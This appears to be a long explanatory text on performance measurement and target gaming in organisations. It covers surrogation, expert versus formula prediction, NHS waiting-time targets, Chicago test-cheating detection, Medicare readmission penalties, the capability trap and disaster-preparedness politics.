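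### When people mistake the measure for the goal

These designs assume that staff know the difference between the measure and the goal and may exploit it. In surrogation, people lose sight of that difference. For example, a manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may come to think of the survey score as satisfaction itself, and can then harm satisfaction while sincerely trying to improve it.

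Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how bonuses affect managers' tendency to treat a performance measure as if it were the strategy it represents. In two experiments, participants acted as managers whose pay depended on either one measure of their company's strategy or several. Those paid on one measure were more likely to treat it as the strategy. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the bonus, and also when favouring the old measure would lose participants money, so self-interest does not fully explain it. Choi and colleagues attribute it to a habit of replacing a hard question, such as whether a decision serves the strategy, with an easier one, such as whether it raises the score.

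Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, ran a related online experiment. Eighty people played the manager of a town's water plant and chose among nine treatments that traded lower costs against water quality. Half received fixed pay and half a share of the savings. On a scale from one to nine, where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference. But people in the bonus group may have just wanted the money, so this is weaker evidence of surrogation than the choices in *Lost in Translation* that went against participants' own interest.

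Removing the bonus tied to a measure may not stop managers from treating the measure as the goal. *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that managers did this after merely being shown a measure, even when it had no effect on their pay. Its explanation is that keeping the goal in mind takes more effort than accepting the figure. A company that collects a figure "for information only" should therefore still expect it to influence decisions. The use of a measure can also change. Manheim describes how a British reading test for young children, which researchers had found useful for spotting pupils at risk, became a way of grading teachers and schools.

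Besides using several measures, companies can give managers a say in choosing the strategy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that participants who helped to select the strategy surrogated less. Only discussing the strategy did not have the same effect. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), an experiment on product innovation, found that a flexible measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and the decisions had opportunity costs. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* explains that flexibility here means letting managers modify their measures as new needs arise.

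Flexible measures also make it easy for a dishonest manager to hide poor results. One compromise is to let managers propose changes to the measures and have someone else approve them before the year's results are known. The experiments used short, simulated decisions, so they are better evidence that surrogation happens than of how much it harms a real company.

### Muller's case for judgement, and the record of formulas

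The historian Jerry Z. Muller uses the term "metric fixation" for the belief that organisations can and should replace professional judgement, gained through experience and talent, with standardised numerical comparisons, and that tying rewards to those numbers is the best way to motivate people. He argues that this fixation encourages gaming, as when surgeons improve their published results by refusing difficult patients. It also takes up staff time, and it discourages experiments because a measure can only reward progress towards a goal already set.

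Muller's best-known example is the group of intelligence analysts who located Osama bin Laden. They worked for years, and their measured productivity would have been zero until they succeeded. This is a good argument against judging such work by monthly results. But a team following a hopeless lead would also have scored zero every month, so to decide which team to keep funding, a superior would have to read the analysis or ask someone who could.

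Muller objects to "excessive measurement and inappropriate measurement", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, but he does not want to abolish measurement. The disagreement is therefore about which decisions to leave to experts, and there is a lot of evidence against leaving one kind of decision to them.

Psychologists have tested whether experts or formulas make better predictions from the same information about a person, such as test results and life history. The experts weigh the information informally, while the formulas combine it by a fixed rule. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always predicted as well as experts or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*,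 a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about equally well in most of the others.

A formula can outperform expert judgement partly because it produces the same result from the same facts every time, while an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next. Experts also tend to give too much weight to vivid details. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads Muller as saying that experienced people should simply decide. A promotion panel that has test scores, past results and structured interview ratings will probably do better to add them up with fixed weights than to discuss them and form an impression.

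A formula still needs people to supply the facts, and people are better at gathering information than at combining it. Suppose a plant uses a formula based on age, running hours and vibration to rank its 200 machines for inspection. A fitter walking past one of them smells hot insulation. No sensor records smells, so the machine's ranking does not change. The fitter is right to stop the machine, but that is no evidence that the fitter could rank the other 199 better than the formula does. People are needed to notice what nobody has measured and to decide what the formula should predict.

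The studies also mostly concern prediction, where the person being assessed gains little by changing the inputs. Goodhart's law applies to a formula that decides bonuses, so the formula's accuracy before it carried a reward is not enough evidence for using it as a target. This supports Muller's argument about pay more than his argument about diagnosis or selection.

### Faults of human ratings

When a company asks for judgement, it usually gets a rating from the employee's own manager. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) summarises research on two common faults in such ratings, leniency (rating everyone too highly) and centrality (giving nearly everyone the same score). Both can be ways for managers to protect themselves, since they have to deal with the consequences of an honest low rating. Training managers to be more accurate may therefore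 achieve little unless someone else shares the blame for bad news.

A company can partly correct for both faults by comparing each rating with the assessor's other ratings. Suppose one assessor's scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An employee given 8.5 by the first assessor is (8.5 − 8)/0.5 = 1 standard deviation above average. An employee given 8 by the second is (8 − 6)/1.5 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations above average, and so ranks higher despite the lower score. The comparison is fair only if the two teams are about equally good. Both assessors can rate the same few pieces of work to check this.

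Favouritism is harder to correct because it raises only some people's scores. Manheim warns that subjective ratings reward staff for flattering the assessor and looking busy. If colleagues replace the manager as assessors and compete for a fixed prize, each can gain by marking the others down. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* cites research in which people worked less hard as such sabotage became more likely. It is therefore safer to give peer comments to an assessor as information than to count them as votes on a bonus.

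An AI evaluator has no personal ties to staff, but evidence on how staff respond to one is mixed. Two experiments in the American Accounting Association abstracts reached opposite results. Fumagalli found that people were less creative with an AI evaluator than with a human one if the AI gave numerical scores that affected rewards. Without scores, or without rewards, there was no significant difference. Mao and colleagues found that people submitted more and better ideas when an AI evaluated them. The studies used different tasks and rewards, so a company would need to test the effect on its own work.

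Assessors also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose Lind has a gearbox that the company will scrap in three months. Replacing it now would cost £20,000. Leaving it carries a 2% risk of a breakdown that would cost £500,000, so the expected cost is £10,000. Lind leaves it, and it breaks. The decision was right on the figures available, but few review panels would say so after a £500,000 loss. If panels punish such decisions, managers will replace every gearbox. Meanwhile, a manager who ignores a 20% risk will receive no criticism if the gearbox happens not to break. The remedy is to record the options, estimated risks and reasons when the decision is made, and to have an assessor rate that record before learning the result.

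### A procedure for one department

A maintenance department could apply all this as follows.

1. Agree on the goal with the people who will be judged, and write it at the top of every report. Here it might be "machines that run safely, this year and later".
2. Sort the work into items that get a figure and items that get a written judgement. An item should get a figure if it happens often, if people would agree on the count, and if an auditor could check it.

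| Item | How to record it | Safeguard against distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of lost production | Figure | Report old and new machines separately |
| Average restart time | Figure | Pair with repairs that fail again within 30 days |
| Overdue inspections, a leading indicator | Figure | Open up a random 5% of machines logged as inspected |
| Quality of inspections | Written judgement | An engineer from another plant examines the same machines |
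| Faults noticed that were on no checklist | Written judgement | Describe the fault and what the fitter did |
| Decisions to replace or defer | Written judgement | Rate the note made at the time before seeing the outcome |

3. Combine the figures with fixed weights, published in advance. Ask for the written judgements before the assessor sees the combined score, so that the score does not influence them.
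4. Name the people who may overrule a figure. A shift supervisor should be able to stop or inspect any machine at once, whatever its ranking. Only someone outside the department should be able to change a score that affects pay, and the person who benefits should have no part in it.
5. Require a short note for each overruling, written before the result is known. It should give the figure, the decision and the fact that the figure missed. "Smell of hot insulation" is a reason, and "experience" is not.
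6. Test the overrulings. When a supervisor inspects one machine in place of another that the formula ranked higher, inspect both. Suppose this happens 40 times in a year, and in 16 cases exactly one of the two machines has a serious fault. If the supervisor picked the faulty one in 12 of the 16, keep the power to overrule, because a result at least that good would occur only about 4% of the time if the supervisor and the formula were equally good. If the supervisor was right in only 4 of the 16, ask for a second opinion before future changes to the ranking, but leave the power to stop a machine in an emergency.
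7. Sort the notes by reason and by beneficiary once a year. If one reason keeps proving right, start recording that fact and add it to the formula. If one supervisor's friends receive most of the upward changes in pay, have someone else review those cases without names.

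## Checking whether a target improved the work or only the figure

Suppose Ward's company sets a target of three hours for restarting a machine, and within a year the average falls from four hours to three. The crew may have become faster, or it may now start the clock when the first fitter arrives instead of when the machine stops. Both can happen at once, so an evaluator who discovers that the crew changed the timing still has to find out how much of the one-hour reduction came from faster work.

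Several tests can help. Most of them have examples from England's National Health Service (NHS), because researchers have studied its waiting-time targets in many different ways.

### "Targets and terror"

In 2000 the average wait for a hip replacement in England was 244 days, which the health economics institute OHE (2016) places among the longest in an international comparison. That year the government announced maximum waits for planned hospital treatment. The limit fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Emergency departments and ambulance services also had targets. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs, and academics called the policy "targets and terror".

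The reported figures improved quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) notes that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for planned admission. In the countries that had not adopted the regime, the shares were 10% (Scotland), 16% (Wales) and 22% (Northern Ireland). But the trusts supplied much of the data that decided their own ratings, and nobody audited it systematically.

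### Bunching at the threshold

Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Without a target, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from minute to minute once most ambulances have arrived. A jump just before eight minutes and a gap just after suggest that the target affected either the work or the records.

Suppose an ambulance service with an eight-minute target records 100 responses in the seventh minute after the call, 130 in the eighth, 30 in the ninth and 60 in the tenth. A straight line from 100 to 60 would give about 87 in the eighth minute and 73 in the ninth. The eighth minute has 43 more than that and the ninth has 43 fewer, so about 43 responses have probably moved from the ninth minute to the eighth. Inspectors found evidence that a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times to under eight minutes,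 and some of these trusts' records had a spike of this kind.

Emergency departments had a spike too, just before four hours, but it mostly reflected real changes in care. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) studied 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 under the later form of the target, which required departments to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. To see whether staff had altered the times, they looked at the last digit of each recorded wait. Genuine waits should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and on this test fewer than 1% of the records looked wrong.

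Gruber and colleagues then estimated what the waits would have been without the target. They fitted a curve to waits of under three hours and over six hours 40 minutes, which they assumed the target had not affected, and used it to fill in the range between. For patients in that range, the target cut the average wait by 21 minutes. Patients whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four waited 59 minutes less.

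They then compared deaths. Patients who would otherwise have stayed longer tend to be sicker, so moving them out within the time limit changes the mix of patients on each side of it. After correcting for this, they found that the death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, apparently to meet the target, since these patients received little extra treatment there. Costs rose by about 5%. The target therefore saved lives, although it also distorted medical decisions.

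Shorter waits explain the lower mortality better than extra admissions do. Waits and mortality both fell more for patients with more dangerous conditions, but their admissions didn't rise more. When wards were full, doctors had less room to admit extra patients, yet the effect on deaths was about the same.

The estimate depends on staff not having picked out healthier patients to hurry through. The patients they hurried were similar in age to the others and had slightly worse medical histories, so any bias probably makes the benefit look too small. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports supporting evidence from another English study, which covered more than 5 million patients and found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

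### Measuring again, without the reward

Cheating that is spread evenly across the figures doesn't produce a spike, so an evaluator also needs a second source. The best second source measures the same thing but doesn't affect anyone's pay or job.

The NHS could check its reported emergency waits against a survey of patients. In 2004/05 trusts reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in the survey said so. This gap is hard to interpret because patients may misremember how long they waited. The change over time is more useful, because a steady error in memory would cancel out. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits had improved, though a large minority of patients still reported waiting longer than four hours.

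An outsider can also go back to the original records. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An evaluator who treated every error as deliberate would have wrongly accused many managers.

A Welsh health board recently under-reported its waiting list by mistake. It left one code out of its monthly returns between April and September 2025, according to *Coding error responsible for health board under-reporting hospital waiting list figures* (Jones, 2026). Staff discovered the error by comparing the returns with the weekly figures that managers used to run the service. For August, the board had reported 199,131 waiting cases instead of 203,915, a difference of about 2%. The comparison took little effort because the board already had both sets of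 figures.

### Comparing England with Scotland

Even accurate figures may improve for reasons unrelated to a target. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used Scotland to estimate how waits in England would have changed without a target. The two countries had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. The study subtracted the change in Scottish waits between 1997 and 2004 from the change in English waits. It used hospital records of treated patients, so removing someone from a waiting list could not shorten the wait it measured.

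The policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. The shortest waits rose by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11% more planned patients than the Scottish trend implied, so they had not shortened waits simply by treating fewer people. NHS budgets were growing, but the fall in longer waits remained after the researchers allowed for spending and staffing.

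To check whether other work had suffered, Propper and colleagues looked at emergency admissions and the length of planned patients' hospital stays. Neither changed significantly. Deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, which is surprising for a target on planned treatment. When the researchers compared English hospitals under more and less pressure from the target, they found no link between that pressure and deaths, so something else probably explains the fall. The results are still evidence against a large rise in deaths.

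But national averages can miss serious local harm. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. National death rates would not have shown this. To find such harm, an evaluator should ask which other tasks use the same staff, rooms or hours as the rewarded one, and check what happened to the people who depended on those tasks. In the eye clinic, this meant reading the hospital's incident forms.

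### Waiting lists and league tables in 2025 and 2026

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised that 92% of patients would again start treatment within 18 weeks. The published list for England then shrank, from a peak of 7.77 million treatments in September 2023 to 7.25 million in January 2026. Critics asked how much of this came from treating people. Anyone with the monthly data can start from a simple sum:

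change in the list = new referrals − treatments − other removals

Patients are also removed from the list if they have died, gone private or failed to answer a message asking whether they still need care. Paul, in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*, reports more than 250,000 removals in January 2026, nearly 15% more than in December. The list fell by 44,000 that month. If removals had stayed at December's level, roughly 32,000 lower, it would have fallen by only about 12,000.

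One month is weak evidence, particularly when it is compared with December, which includes holidays. NHS England, the body that runs the service, called it "completely misleading" to attribute the fall to removals. It said removals had been stable for three years and made up 14% of all departures from the list in 2025, down from 17% in 2019. It attributed the fall to record numbers of appointments, tests and scans.

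However, hospitals had a financial reason to remove people from the list. *Waiting times* (2026), a critical post on the blog Trust the Evidence, says hospitals received about £33 for each patient they reviewed and removed, and that this led to about 567,000 removals between April and September 2025. The list later grew again, from 7.11 million in March 2026 to 7.28 million in May. This does not prove that the removals were wrong, since a list also grows when doctors refer more patients.

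The published totals don't show whether the right people were removed from the waiting list. NHS England could ask outside clinicians to review a random sample of the people removed, and count how many rejoin the list within six months. It could also pay hospitals the same fee for every record they check, whether or not the patient stays on the list, so that the fee gives them no extra reason to remove people.

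League tables also returned in September 2025, when NHS England began ranking trusts every quarter on a score that combines waiting times, safety, finances and other measures. Specialist hospitals took the top places in the first table, led by Moorfields, an eye hospital in London. A trust in deficit could not enter the top two of the four main bands, however good its care. A patient choosing a hospital for heart surgery would therefore learn little from its rank. The old star ratings had the same weakness. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

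### Catching teachers who changed the answers

When no second measure exists, the figures may still contain traces of cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers or other school staff in Chicago who had altered their pupils' answers on a multiple-choice test. They had every answer from pupils in grades three to seven over several years, and used two kinds of signal to detect cheating.

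One signal is a large rise in scores that disappears a year later, since altered answers teach pupils nothing. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by its gain this year and by the same pupils' gain next year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

score signal = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class at 0.98 this year and 0.05 next year gets 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86. A class with a gifted teacher might be at 0.98 and then 0.50, which gives 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21.

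The other signal is the pattern of pupils' answers. A teacher cheating in a hurry will fill in the same answers to a run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test and whether the matches were concentrated in a few questions. Finally, they looked for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

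Either signal can appear without cheating, so the estimate of cheating depends on how often they occur together. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 classes and flags the top 5% on each signal. If the signals were unrelated, about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 classes would be in both groups by chance. If 13 are, that is about ten more than chance would explain. Jacob and Levitt used a version of this calculation that allowed for the slight correlation between the signals in ordinary classes. They estimated that staff had cheated on at least one part of the test in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on the cut-offs.

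The true share was probably higher. When the researchers themselves changed six answers per pupil for half a class, their method caught the fraud less than 60% of the time. It caught only 4% of cases in which they changed three answers per pupil for a quarter of the class. But it wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised half their pupils' scores by six questions.

In 2002 the school system let them test the method directly. A few weeks after the official test, more than 100 classrooms took a second test under controlled conditions. The table gives the average gains since the previous year, in the test's own units.

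| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating, reading | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspected of cheating, maths | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains but normal answers, reading | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Large gains but normal answers, maths | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random, both subjects | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half their gain in reading and about a third in maths, while classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of theirs. The random group was needed to show how far scores drop on a retest when nobody has cheated. The results support using the signals to decide which classes to retest, but not to dismiss a teacher without a retest.

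Cheating increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996 Chicago put schools with poor reading results on probation, and it later made weak pupils repeat a year. The average rate of cheating on a given test was 1.1%. In a class one standard deviation below average, the estimated rate rose by 0.43 percentage points in response to probation and by about 0.65 points after the policy of making pupils repeat a year began. The rate did not change significantly in classes with above-average results.

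### The dispute over American readmission penalties

Researchers can also disagree for years about a target's effects, despite having millions of records. Since October 2012 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients too often return within 30 days of going home. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

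*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) reports that the readmission rate for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while the rate for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. The first fall was 1.5 percentage points larger, which is a rough estimate of the penalties' effect. The estimate may be too low if hospitals responded by improving care for all their patients.

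It may also be too high. Hospitals can keep a returning patient under observation without formally admitting them, and such stays rose from 2.6% to 4.7% for the penalised conditions. But Zuckerman and colleagues found that the hospitals where observation increased most were not the ones where readmissions fell most, so relabelling probably wasn't the main cause of the fall.

A change in paperwork accounts for more of the measured improvement. Medicare divides a hospital's readmissions by the number expected given how ill its patients are. Around the time Congress approved the penalties, new billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. If 20 patients return and 20 were expected, the ratio is 1. If fuller records of the same patients raise the expected number to 22, the ratio falls to 0.91, even though the same number returned. *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to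 Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody and colleagues, 2019) found that correcting for this removed about half of the measured improvement.

The evidence on deaths is less clear. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million Medicare hospital stays and found that, after the programme began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. For heart failure, the extra rise was about a quarter of a percentage point. Khera and colleagues (2018), also using Medicare records, found that deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia, and that the programme did not speed up the increase.

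Researchers disagree partly about how to project the earlier trend, because a small difference in its slope can create or remove an effect of this size. The result also depends on when the count starts. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days after discharge. Deaths after discharge can rise simply because more patients go home or to a hospice to die. And because the penalties covered most American hospitals at once, researchers had no comparison group like Scotland. On this evidence, the penalties probably reduced readmissions by less than the headline figures suggest, and a small rise in deaths from heart failure remains possible.

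### Real gains alongside gaming

Propper and colleagues measured gaming and improvement in the same English hospitals. For each hospital, they calculated the share of patients on the waiting list who would exceed the time limit unless treated within three months. They then compared a hospital under heavy pressure with one under light pressure, where this share was about ten percentage points lower. The hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter. It also removed about 180 more people from the list and suspended about 70 more, which paused their recorded waiting time.

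Some of those 250 changes were probably legitimate, and others may have left people without care they needed. Even if all of them were gaming, the pressure led to 400 more admissions. An evaluator who found only the 250 changes might have recommended abolishing a target that was getting more people treated.

Targets seem to have improved the figure more than the work where altering the record was much easier than doing the work. An ambulance trust could change a recorded response time from eight and a half minutes to seven and three quarters by editing an entry on a computer. In Chicago, school staff handled the answer sheets after the test to clean up stray pencil marks, and a teacher with a weak class had few honest ways to raise its scores by the spring. English hospitals, by contrast, knew years in advance how the limits on waits for planned treatment would tighten, and they had growing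 budgets to help them reorganise.

A target is also more likely to improve the work when the measure is itself part of the goal. A long wait in an emergency department is dangerous, so shortening it did some good even where the motive was to avoid a fine. A readmission, however, is only a sign that something may have gone wrong, and sometimes it is the right treatment. A hospital that turns away a returning patient improves its readmission rate but may harm the patient.

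When the tests show both gaming and improvement, an organisation should usually try to repair the target before deciding to drop it. Ward's company could use the machine's sensor to start the clock. The eye hospital could have limited delays to follow-up appointments. A hospital can have someone outside the waiting-list office approve each removal from the list.

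## Giving credit for work that pays off late

Even with accurate figures, a review that comes too early can reward the wrong work. Maintenance and training take up time now and bring benefits months or years later, so a manager who cuts them often looks better for a while. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how organisations get stuck in this pattern, which they call the capability trap.

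They wanted to know why so many firms adopt improvement methods that work elsewhere and then get little from them. Over a decade they did more than a dozen case studies in telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil, cars and recreational products. They watched the work, interviewed the people doing it, and collected records and performance figures. They first developed the theory from two improvement programmes at a large carmaker, then built simulations of it.

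### The four loops of the capability trap

Capability here means how much a process produces per hour of work. It grows when people spend time on improvement and upkeep, and declines as machines age, staff leave and procedures go out of date. When output falls short of what senior managers want, four feedback loops start to operate.

- **Working harder.** Managers press for more output, staff put in more hours, and output rises at once.
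- **Working smarter.** Managers put time into training, maintenance or finding the causes of faults. Output rises later, after a few months for a simple machine and perhaps several years for product development.
- **Shortcuts.** Staff who have no more hours to give skip upkeep and spend the time on production. This also raises output at once, because capability takes time to wear away.
- **Reinvestment.** If capability rises, staff meet their targets more easily and have more time for upkeep. If it falls, they miss their targets, come under more pressure and cut upkeep again.

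Shortcuts trap an organisation when they turn the reinvestment loop into a vicious cycle. A supervisor at a car company described team leaders who had to pack a set number of parts. Even when a fifth of their output was scrap, they refused to stop the line and fix the cause, because they would have missed their target. Similarly, an engineering office wanted a library of reusable designs, but each engineer finished sooner by not writing up the work, so the firm could not reuse designs as it had planned.

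### Why pressure seems to work

Managers usually miss the damage because they see signs that pressure is working. Suppose they demand six more productive hours a week from each employee. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. Managers see six hours' worth of extra output and credit all of it to extra effort, so they think pressure raised effort three times as much as it did.

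Managers also conclude that staff had been slacking. When capability falls months later, output drops again, and staff seem to have gone back to slacking. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error. Staff make the error worse by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be found first. Managers who discover the shortcuts trust their staff less and watch them more closely.

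The six hours are an illustration, and the case studies do not measure how large the error usually is. Some staff are idle, and pressure then makes them work harder, as managers expect. A firm can find out whether staff are working harder or cutting training and maintenance by recording the hours spent on both alongside output. In the example, the record would show four hours missing from training and maintenance.

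### How an annual review rewards the damage

A small model shows how long the damage can go unnoticed. Suppose a maintenance crew divides a 40-hour week between production and upkeep.

output this month = weekly hours of production × capability

capability next month = 0.98 × capability + 0.004 × weekly hours of upkeep

The crew starts with 35 hours of production, five hours of upkeep and a capability of 1. Upkeep adds 0.02 to capability each month, exactly what wear takes away, so output stays at 35 units a month, or 420 a year.

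A new manager switches to 39 hours of production and one of upkeep. Output jumps to 39 in the first month. It falls below 35 in the eighth month and ends the year at 32.8, about 6% lower than before. But the year's total is 429, about 2% higher, so the annual review shows an improvement and the manager gets a bonus.

| Weekly hours of upkeep | Output, year 1 | Output, year 2 | Output, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
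| 5 throughout | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| 1 throughout | 429 | 357 | 300 |
| 1 in the first year, then 5 | 429 | 355 | 369 |
| 9 throughout | 403 | 460 | 505 |

The manager who raises upkeep to nine hours has the worst first year and by far the best third year. A successor who inherits the neglected plant and restores upkeep produces 355 in the second year, slightly less than if the neglect had continued, so neglect would look better at a second annual review too.

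The neglect gained nine units, but the later losses are much larger. After a year of neglect, capability is about 0.17 below where it started. Once upkeep returns to five hours, the loss is 35 × 0.17 ≈ 6 units in the first month and shrinks by 2% each month after that, which adds up to 6/0.02 = 300 units.

These results depend on slow wear. If capability lost 10% a month instead of 2%, and each hour of upkeep restored five times as much, the same cut would reduce the first year's output by 24%, and an annual review would catch it. Before choosing a review period, an evaluator should ask how long the plant could go without upkeep before anyone noticed.

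### Executives and quarterly earnings

Company executives often face a review every three months, when investors compare the firm's earnings with forecasts. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 firms. They found that 78% would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth, and 55% would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast.

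Only about 10% of the people approached replied, and a survey records what executives say they would do rather than what they do. But few people have a reason to exaggerate behaviour like this. Most of the executives defended it. They expected investors to overreact to a missed forecast and thought a small long-term loss was the lesser evil.

They may often be right. Accounting researchers have found that firms that meet forecasts tend to do well afterwards, which seems to conflict with the capability trap. In *Making the Numbers?*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) try to reconcile the two with a model much like the one above, in which a firm divides its effort between earning revenue now and maintaining capability. Its parameter γ sets how strongly managers shift effort towards earning revenue when revenue falls short.

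Capability always recovers after a bad period if γ is 1 or less, but there is a tipping point if γ is above 1. A firm that stays above the tipping point gets smoother earnings with little long-term harm. If it drops below, falling capability reduces revenue, managers move still more effort out of upkeep, and the firm declines until it fails. In one simulation with γ at 1.5, a firm recovered fully from a temporary 25% drop in revenue but collapsed after a 30% drop.

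This would explain why short-termism is common and disaster is rare. It also means experience is a poor guide: a manager who cut training in two mild recessions and won praise both times has learned nothing about where the tipping point lies, and will probably cut deeper in the third. The collapse depends on managers sticking to the same rule as capability falls, and Rahmandad and colleagues accept that many would eventually notice, though perhaps too late. The model can't be used to locate a real firm's tipping point, but it is a good reason not to treat past success at cutting upkeep as proof that the next cut is safe.

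### Whether voters reward disaster prevention

Governments may have to wait far longer than firms for prevention to pay off, and voters judge them at elections in the meantime. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from floods, storms, earthquakes and fires. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

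Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Over about the same period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Voters' short memories do not seem to explain the result, because relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years. Voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to them directly.

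Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth, in four steps.

1. They compared damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, allowing for relief and earlier damage. Spending 1% more went with 0.105% less damage.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing 49.4 by 6.7 gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.
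4. The benefit continues into later cycles but shrinks. They assumed 4% interest and 6% wear a year, which over four years come to factors of 1.17 and 1.26. The total is 7.37/(1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

The standard error in the first step implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 estimate. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would probably achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent work. Even $3 would be a good return, though, so the case for spending more is less uncertain than the $15 figure itself.

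In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median share for preparedness was 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is below half, but it is far above the actual share, since by their count federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Respondents who first read that preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more than the others. People who had lived through disasters did not favour preparedness more than anyone else.

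Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found that 69% of Americans would put prevention first and 20% would put relief first. They argue that Healy and Malhotra measured what wins votes, which differs from what voters want because people can't reward spending they have never heard of.

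Both sets of findings can be right. Survey respondents are told about the spending and give up nothing by supporting it, whereas voters in an election aren't told about it and do have to give something up. The surveys are therefore good evidence that voters don't oppose prevention, but weaker evidence that a president would gain by paying for it. Gilens and colleagues also have some evidence from real votes, where ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. But those ballots named the project, which doesn't happen in a presidential election.

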